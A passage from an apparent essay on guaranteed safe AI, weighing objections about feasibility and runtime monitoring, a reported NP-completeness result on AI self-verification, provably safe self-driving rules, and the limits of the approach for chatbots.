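A commenter on the same reply calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, and says that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The objection to monitoring is wrong for a conditional guarantee, since a monitor can check whether the conditions still hold. The objection about feasibility is harder to answer, because a model cautious enough to be almost certainly sound may permit no actions, just as a very large norm bound can keep SafeOpt at its starting gain. Whether a model can be cautious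 enough to trust and still permit useful actions has to be settled separately for each application.

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that the limits of specifying safe behaviour are fundamental. He reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of an AI system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But designers don't need to verify every possible system, and can choose one that is easy to verify, like the 32-line monitor.

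Self-driving cars are a more promising case. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* describes driving rules under which a car provably won't cause a crash if its sensors are correct and other road users obey the law. A drunk driver could still hit such a car, but the guarantee is useful because engineers can measure how often sensors fail and add that rate to the bound. Nobody has a comparable model for chatbots, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that language is too open a domain for this approach. It recommends starting with systems that science already describes well, such as power grids and supply chains.
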